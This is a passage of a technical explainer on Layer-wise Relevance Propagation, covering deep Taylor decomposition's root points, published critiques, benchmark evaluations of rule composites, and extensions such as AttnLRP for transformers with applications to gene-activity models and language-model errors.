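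LRP-γ uses the direction $d_j = a_j(1 + \gamma \cdot 1_{w_{jk} > 0})$, where the indicator is 1 for a positive weight and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $w_{jk}$ gives $a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)$, the numerator of the rule. With $\gamma = 1$, the direction is $(2, 2)$, the step is $1/4$ and the root point is $(0.5, 1.5)$, so the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. Sixt and Landgraf's pseudocode has the correct direction, but their main text has $1 + \gamma a_j \cdot 1_{w_{jk} > 0}$, which would give shares of 1.2 and −0.2.

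For a pixel, the $z^B$ direction is $x_i - l_i$ when the weight is positive and $x_i - h_i$ when it is negative. Multiplying this direction by the weight gives $q_{ij}$ in the rule. In the earlier example, where pixels of 0.5 and 0 had weights of 2 and −1, the direction is $(0.5, -1)$, the step is $1/2$, and the root point is $(0.25, 0.5)$. Each pixel therefore receives a relevance of 0.5.

The rule includes pixel bounds because the nearest root may be an impossible image, such as one with pixels darker than black. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* restricts the search to the line between the actual image and the permitted image that excites the neuron least, since every point on that line is a permitted image.

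The table lists the reference points for the one-neuron example, including those for the $z^+$ and $w^2$ rules. The $z^+$ reference point is reached by changing only the inputs with positive weights, and the $w^2$ reference point is the root nearest to the input.

| Rule | Reference point | Distance from (1, 2) | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 3, −2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | (0.2, 0.4) | 1.79 | 2.4, −1.6 |
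| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| $z^+$ | (0.67, 2) | 0.33 | 1, 0 |
| $w^2$ | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.32 | 0.9, 0.1 |

A constant $c_k$ is more plausible when the root point is close, since fewer neurons are likely to switch on or off along the way. This is a reason to prefer LRP-γ to LRP-0 in the lower layers, which have the most neurons above them that could switch. The same reasoning favours the $z^+$ and $w^2$ rules even more, so it doesn't justify the castle composite in particular.

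### Deriving a rule and justifying it

Given the relevance model, the theory yields the formulas, but the one-neuron example gives reason to doubt that it shows they are the right ones. The point $(3, 9)$ is also a root, since the neuron's sum there is $3 \times 3 - 9 = 0$, and both activations are positive, as the outputs of ReLU neurons should be. With this root, the shares are $3 \times (1 - 3) = -6$ and $-1 \times (2 - 9) = 7$. The input that excited the neuron gets a large negative share, and the input that inhibited it gets the only positive one.

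Nobody proposes such a rule, but it conserves relevance and has a root point, just as LRP-γ does. If no weight is zero, any set of shares that adds up to 1 has a root point. Dividing each desired share by its weight gives the required direction $d$. Some further requirement, such as staying close to the actual activations, is needed to exclude the absurd choices.

The developers originally required the root point to lie in the layer's input domain, which led them to the $z^+$ rule for inputs that can't be negative and the $w^2$ rule for unrestricted ones. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the domain doesn't determine a unique root. They also find the 2019 chapter's reasons for mixing rules, such as entangled concepts and spurious variations, rather vague. They contrast deep Taylor decomposition, which has no comparable uniqueness result, with Shapley values, a method from game theory that gives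 the only division of a payoff among players satisfying a certain set of four axioms.

The distinction matters because people cite the theory as a reason to trust the heatmaps. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, co-written by Samek, which says that LRP's "theoretical underpinning" makes it "a trustworthy and robust explanation method".

### What happens over many layers

Sixt and Landgraf also analyse the recursion without assuming that $c_k$ is constant. They use the exact function for each relevance and require only that every expansion be valid. They prove that a layer's root points must then stay within the linear region of the network from that layer upward. Working layer by layer therefore doesn't make the regions any larger, even though it was meant to avoid the problems of a whole-network expansion.

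Their next result concerns root points that stay fixed when the input changes slightly. In that case the relevances of the inputs are

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. With a root point at the origin, this is gradient × input. Sixt and Landgraf add that one fixed root point per linear region would be a legitimate choice, and even a convenient one, since a program would have to search each region only once. The relevances could then jump at every boundary between regions, as the gradient does, whereas the theory's developers had wanted something more stable.

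This formula has a single root point $\tilde{x}$ for the whole input, but LRP-γ can use a different one for each hidden neuron. In the two-input network at $(1, 2)$, it uses $(0.5, 1.5)$ for the first hidden neuron and about $(0.57, 0.29)$ for the second. Even if both points are held fixed, $x_2$ receives −1 from the first neuron and 3.43 from the second, a total of 2.43, although the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero. So fixed root points reduce the method to gradient × input only if the neurons share them. When they don't, every slope in the calculation is still an ordinary gradient, and the root points chosen in the higher layers don't affect the result.

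Letting root points move with the input allows too much freedom. Suppose neuron $j$ receives a relevance of $a_j - \tilde{a}_j$, with $a_j = 2$ and $\tilde{a}_j = 1$. To pass this relevance further down, the next expansion uses the slope of the relevance with respect to $a_j$. The slope is 1 if $\tilde{a}_j$ stays fixed. If $\tilde{a}_j$ rises by 5 for every unit that $a_j$ rises, the slope is $1 - 5 = -4$, which reverses the sign of the relevance assigned to the inputs below. The root point is 1 in both cases, so requiring it to lie in the right region does not prevent this.

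Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of moving root points could justify any explanation, and that the theory is therefore insufficient. This conclusion is about what the theory permits, and it doesn't imply that LRP-γ's heatmaps are arbitrary, since a fixed formula determines its root points and the relevance model ignores how they move. But that formula then needs support from outside the theory.

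They also considered replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function such as softplus, which would remove the boundaries between regions. Each expansion would then add a higher derivative, up to the $n$th in a network of $n$ layers, and it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave.

### The root-point experiment

LRP programs use the relevance model, which does not guarantee that the root points lie in the correct linear region. To test whether they do, Sixt and Landgraf built a network with ten inputs, three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, random weights, and biases of zero or below. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1 and explicitly calculated the root points for LRP-0, LRP-γ with $\gamma = 1$, the $w^2$ rule and the $z^+$ rule. They then compared the network's gradient at each root point with its gradient at the input. Points in the same linear region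 must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can too, so the test could miss some root points outside the correct region.

With each of the four rules, some root points fell outside the input's region. Some root points also produced exactly the same network output as the input, which left no difference in output for an explanation to account for.

The network was tiny and untrained. Sixt and Landgraf argue that one counterexample refutes a general claim, and they expect the problem to be worse in larger networks because those have more regions. The experiment doesn't show how often root points leave the region in a trained image classifier, or how much this degrades the heatmap.

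Two details of the test may also have inflated the failures. First, the test compares gradients of the whole network, which can change when a neighbouring neuron switches off even if the relevance under expansion doesn't. In the two-input network, for example, the relevance of the first hidden neuron under LRP-0 is always twice its activation, whatever the second one does. Second, the published pseudocode takes a step proportional to the relevance $R_k$, but the relevance model requires one proportional to the activation $a_k$. These agree only when $c_k = 1$. With $c_k = 2$, the LRP-γ step in the one-neuron example would end at $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0.5, 1.5)$, where the neuron is already off. Neither detail affects the argument that the theory leaves the choice of root point open.

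Sixt (2024) repeated in a doctoral thesis that deep Taylor decomposition is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient × input. One way to make the choice of root points less arbitrary is to learn them from data, as Kindermans and colleagues did in 2018 with PatternAttribution. Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory and recommend methods with a more direct rationale, such as finding which parts of an input one can delete without changing the network's output.

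## How the rules were tested and adopted

Deep Taylor decomposition doesn't single out any one composite, so composites have to be justified by measuring their effect. Researchers had been combining rules for some time, but only because the heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues were the first to measure the effect, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019).

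### The bounding-box test

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used photographs in which annotators had drawn a box around each object. Their basic score, $\mu$, is the share of a map's positive relevance that lies inside the box. Large boxes score well by chance, so a weighted version multiplies this share by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}.$$

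If a box covers a quarter of the image and holds half of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\mu_w$ is 2. A map that spreads relevance evenly over the image has a $\mu_w$ of 1.

They scored about 10,000 photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, using CaffeNet as the classifier, and 50,000 from ImageNet, using VGG-16. Their composites used LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. At the input, some also used the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of their values or weights.

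| Rules | VOC, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.475 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| αβ in every layer, α = 2 | 1.843 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| αβ in every layer, α = 1 (the $z^+$ rule) | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
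| Even spread | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

On VOC, every composite clearly beat every uniform rule. The ImageNet results were less decisive. The composite with α = 1 beat the uniform αβ rule with α = 2 by only about 0.002 on the weighted score and lost to it on the unweighted score.

Among the uniform rules, LRP-0 performed best on VOC and worst on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its poor ImageNet result to gradient shattering, since VGG-16, the network used for ImageNet, is the deeper of the two. The αβ rule tends to highlight every object in view, which they say hurts it on VOC, where one photograph may show several classes.

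The results support changing rules between layers, but they don't cover the combination that Montavon and colleagues used for the castle image, because none of these composites used LRP-γ.

These tests also measure localisation rather than faithfulness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map puts relevance on the water and gets a low localisation score. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked for this by covering either the object or the rest of the image with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, so on average the networks relied mainly on objects, though they may not have done so in every image.

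### When the explained class makes no difference

One test image shows a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. With the same rule in every layer, the maps for "dog" and "cat" looked almost identical, but the composites separated the two animals.

*When Explanations Lie* (2020), by Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf, gives a mathematical reason for this in the case of the $z^+$ rule. One step of the rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix whose entry for neurons $j$ and $k$ is the fraction of $k$'s relevance that goes to $j$. Under $z^+$ these fractions are never negative. As one multiplies more of these matrices together, the product quickly approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of the same column.

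Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% and 60%. The layer below receives 0.7 and 0.3 if all the relevance starts at the first neuron, and 0.4 and 0.6 if it all starts at the second. After four such layers, the results are 0.575 and 0.425 for the first starting point and 0.567 and 0.433 for the second, so the starting point makes almost no difference.

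Choosing a different class to explain changes only the starting relevance, because the fractions that divide relevance among neurons come from the forward pass. Randomising the last layer's weights also leaves the fractions below it unchanged. The top of the network affects only the total relevance, which scales the whole map, and drawing the map as a heatmap usually normalises that scaling away.

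The argument applies only when the fractions are never negative, so it doesn't cover LRP-0, or LRP-γ with a moderate γ. This is why using LRP-0 in the dense layers helps. Sixt and Landgraf accept that maps from the composite with α = 1 change with the class, but they consider the composite only a partial fix. In the convolutional layers, the $z^+$ rule still produces a fixed pattern, and LRP-0 can only scale parts of it up or down. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid of positions, changing the class can adjust the map only at that resolution. Even this requires that distant parts of the image mix little in the convolutional layers.

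### The CLEVR dispute

Arras, Osman and Samek judged the $z^+$ rule much more favourably in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). They used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes with questions about them. The plain background carries no information, and a question about one object's colour can only be answered from that object, so they knew where the relevance should be.

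They trained a network with 12 layers that answered 93.3% of CLEVR's test questions correctly, then scored ten explanation methods on nearly 40,000 simple questions. LRP with $z^+$ in the hidden layers and $z^B$ at the pixels scored highest, placing 85% of its relevance on the target object. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, placed 71% there, and gradient × input placed 43%.

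Composites gave no advantage. Using LRP-ε in the last three layers left the results unchanged or slightly worse, using it in all the dense layers made them clearly worse, and using it in every layer gave very poor results. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on this same benchmark, so the figures show each method's best performance rather than what a user would get without ground truth to tune against.

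They suggested that convergence to rank one might matter only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf tested this by training the same kind of network, which reached 93.47% accuracy. For 1,000 cases, they compared the $z^+$ map for the correct answer with the map for a wrong answer of the same type, and with the map for a different question about the same scene. The maps for the correct and wrong answers looked the same, while a different question moved the relevance to other objects.

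The network's design explains both findings. It combines the question with pairs of image regions before the later dense layers, so a new question changes the activations and therefore the fractions that the $z^+$ rule uses, while a new answer changes nothing below the output. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained the final layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the explanation would stay the same.

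Some of this overlap is reasonable. If the question is about a cube's colour, the evidence for "red" and the evidence against "blue" are both on the cube. But a useful map for "blue" would mark the cube's redness as evidence against that answer, and the $z^+$ rule can't include both positive and negative relevance in one map. CLEVR-XAI doesn't detect this weakness because it scores only the location of the relevance for the answer the network gave.

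Arras and colleagues also questioned randomisation tests, which replace a network's weights with random ones and check whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues had introduced these tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Plain gradients passed them, as did Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. On CLEVR, however, Grad-CAM came last and the gradient did poorly. Arras and colleagues suspected that a randomised network is too different from the one people want explained.

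Alexander Binder and colleagues, including several of LRP's developers, took this further in a 2023 paper on the shortcomings of such tests. They showed that noisy, uninformative maps can score well because noise changes easily. They also argued that channels with large activations tend to keep a strong influence on the output even when the layers above are randomised, so a good explanation should change only partly. This is a sound objection to ranking methods by how much their maps change, but it doesn't apply to the CLEVR replication, which left the network intact and changed only the answer to explain.

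### Software and other models

Whether people use a composite depends partly on their software. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used iNNvestigate, a library for Keras, and the older LRP Toolbox for Caffe, both of which could run their mixtures of LRP-0, αβ and flat rules. Zennit, the PyTorch library by Anders and colleagues, covers the chapter's rules most fully. It has LRP-ε, LRP-γ, $z^B$, $z^+$, αβ and flat rules, and ready-made composites. One composite uses LRP-ε in the dense layers, LRP-γ in the convolutional layers and $z^B$ at the pixels, which is close to the castle composite.

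The R package innsight includes LRP-0, LRP-ε and the αβ rule, and users can choose a rule for each type of layer. Captum uses LRP-ε by default, but its code also includes LRP-γ and the αβ rule with α = 1, which users can assign to individual layers manually, so it is less limited than Anders and colleagues suggest.

The 2019 chapter also extends LRP to models that aren't neural networks. This usually means rewriting the model as layers that compute the same score, then propagating relevance through those layers. For example, a one-class support vector machine, which measures how unusual an input is, becomes a layer of distances to stored examples followed by a pooling layer.

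### Attention and normalisation

The chapter's rules assume that a neuron adds up its inputs using fixed weights. This assumption fails in the attention and normalisation layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models.

In an attention layer, each token (a word or part of one) collects information from other tokens. The network computes a score $Z_i$ for each token $i$ that the receiving token might draw on. This score is the product of a "query" from the receiving token and a "key" from token $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $A_i$ that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum $O = \sum_i A_i V_i$, where the value $V_i$ is the information from token $i$. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so a rule has to specify how much credit each gets.

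Normalisation layers divide every activation by a measure of the activations' overall size. If a layer divides the inputs 3 and 4 by their root mean square, about 3.54, the first output is 0.85. For that output, gradient × input assigns 0.54 to the first input and −0.54 to the second, which sum to zero. The sum is always zero because scaling both inputs by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. Without a special rule, the relevance passed back through a normalisation layer would therefore sum to zero.

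Ameen Ali and colleagues dealt with both problems in 2022 by treating the divisor and the attention weights as constants. In the example, the first input then receives the full 0.85. In attention, all the relevance goes to the values and none to the weights, an approach known as CP-LRP. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues considered this incomplete in *AttnLRP* (2024), because choosing which token to attend to is part of how the model reaches its answer. AttnLRP still passes relevance through normalisation unchanged, but it splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors and sends the weights' half back through the softmax.

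You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the rules. For a single output with relevance $R$, and leaving out the small stabilising term, they are

$$R_{A_i} = R_{V_i} = \frac{A_i V_i}{2\,O}\,R, \qquad R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_{m} R_{A_m}\Big).$$

If two tokens have weights 0.75 and 0.25 and values 4 and 8, they contribute 3 and 2 to an output of 5. If the output's relevance is also 5, CP-LRP assigns relevance of 3 and 2 to the values. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 1 to the values and the same amounts to the weights. If the scores behind these weights were 1.1 and 0, the softmax rule would turn the weights' total relevance of 2.5 into about −0.41 for the first score and 0 for the second. The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score would shift attention towards the token with the smaller value.

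However, the total has fallen from 5 to about 2.1. Achtibat and colleagues derive the softmax rule from a Taylor expansion whose constant term absorbs some of the relevance, much as a bias does. The rule lets AttnLRP trace how the attention weights arose, but relevance is no longer strictly conserved. In their tests on Llama 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, AttnLRP was more faithful than the methods they compared it with.

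You and colleagues found two weaknesses. First, the relevances from equal splitting depend on how a program groups a product. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, computing $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ gives 12, 6 and 6, even though the function and its output are the same. Second, AttnLRP agreed less well than CP-LRP with leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when a single input is removed. They tested this on BERT, a language model that they trained to classify film reviews, and found that treating attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers.

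Leave-one-out isn't a neutral test, though. In the product above, removing any one of the three inputs changes the output by 24, so the effects add up to 72, three times the score that LRP is meant to divide among them. AttnLRP also did better than CP-LRP in tests that insert or delete many inputs in order of relevance.

LRP also has to handle other parts of the transformer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations didn't propagate relevance through the dense blocks between attention layers. Its method passes relevance unchanged through the activation functions in these blocks. *Revisiting LRP* criticises existing methods for ignoring positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the sequence.

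According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the LXT library applies AttnLRP to language models and vision transformers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that automatic differentiation records, so there is less need to write new code for each architecture.

### Comparing the rules on biological data

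Two studies from 2026 compared rules on models of gene activity. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues planted known signals in artificial gene networks and trained graph neural networks to detect them. The signals were a single gene, a hub with its neighbours, a pathway, and a cascade that grew stronger from gene to gene.

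For the hub, pathway and cascade, LRP-ε and LRP-γ always ranked a true signal gene first and put about 93–98% of the relevance on true genes. The αβ and $z^+$ rules ranked a true gene first 60–64% of the time and put about 55–67% of the relevance on true genes. This is the reverse of the CLEVR result, where $z^+$ did best and uniform LRP-ε did very badly.

Each rule ranked the single gene first in only about 27–33% of cases. But the classifier was only about 80% accurate on that task, so some of the failures may be due to the model rather than the explanations. In a separate comparison, where the classifier was perfect, LRP-ε ranked the gene first 70% of the time, while the plain gradient did so every time.

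Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used LRP to examine models that identify a cell's type from its gene activity. They chose the rules for each architecture with a faithfulness test. They disturbed genes in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and tracked the score of the predicted class. If the relevance map is faithful, the score should fall quickly when the most relevant genes are disturbed first and slowly when the least relevant are. The table gives the difference between the areas under the two curves, where a larger difference indicates a more faithful map.

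| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT (blood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

They therefore used constant attention weights for Gemma2 and AttnLRP for the other two. The gaps between the two LRP variants are modest, and the table has no error ranges. Integrated Gradients came close to both on Pythia. Gradient × input did badly throughout, which is good evidence that the special rules matter in transformers.

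Using these rules, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the models relied on established marker genes, which biologists use to recognise cell types. Relevance scores identified these genes better than a ranking by gene activity did. For blood cell subtypes, they did so more strongly when the model's prediction was correct.

A harder task was to predict how cells respond when one gene is disturbed. The researchers used simulated cells, for which they knew which genes regulate which. The relevance of the input genes recovered direct regulatory links only modestly and gave little indication of whether a link was activating or inhibiting. Even a faithful relevance map describes only the model, which may not have learned the biology.

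### Explaining and correcting language models

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to mistakes by small language models. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and a replacement that would have led the model toward a correct answer. They found a suitable pair for 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. They then propagated the difference between the two tokens' scores, so that positive relevance marks support for the mistake.

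In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary with no commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against that choice, but it had no negative relevance, though it did in the larger Qwen3-4B. On the benchmarks for following instructions, using tools and writing code, the relevance map of the input alone revealed a similar pattern in most of the cases the researchers analysed. In mathematics, a substantial share of errors remained unexplained, even after they traced relevance through the hidden layers. One model continued $1.0175^{20} \approx 1.4$ with a 0 instead of a 1, and the relevance of earlier tokens gave no clue to how the model had done the calculation.

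Two of the researchers judged by eye whether a map explained a failure, so they could have accepted explanations that were plausible but wrong. But they also tested the maps by masking the most relevant tokens, and masking about two on average was enough to stop the model from making the mistake.

In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) used AttnLRP to change a model's answers as it produced them. Models that take both images and text sometimes describe objects that aren't there, often when little of the relevance is on the image. At each step, their method adjusts the model's internal keys and values to put more relevance on the image while keeping its predictions close to the originals. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. In captions,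 the share of sentences that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there.
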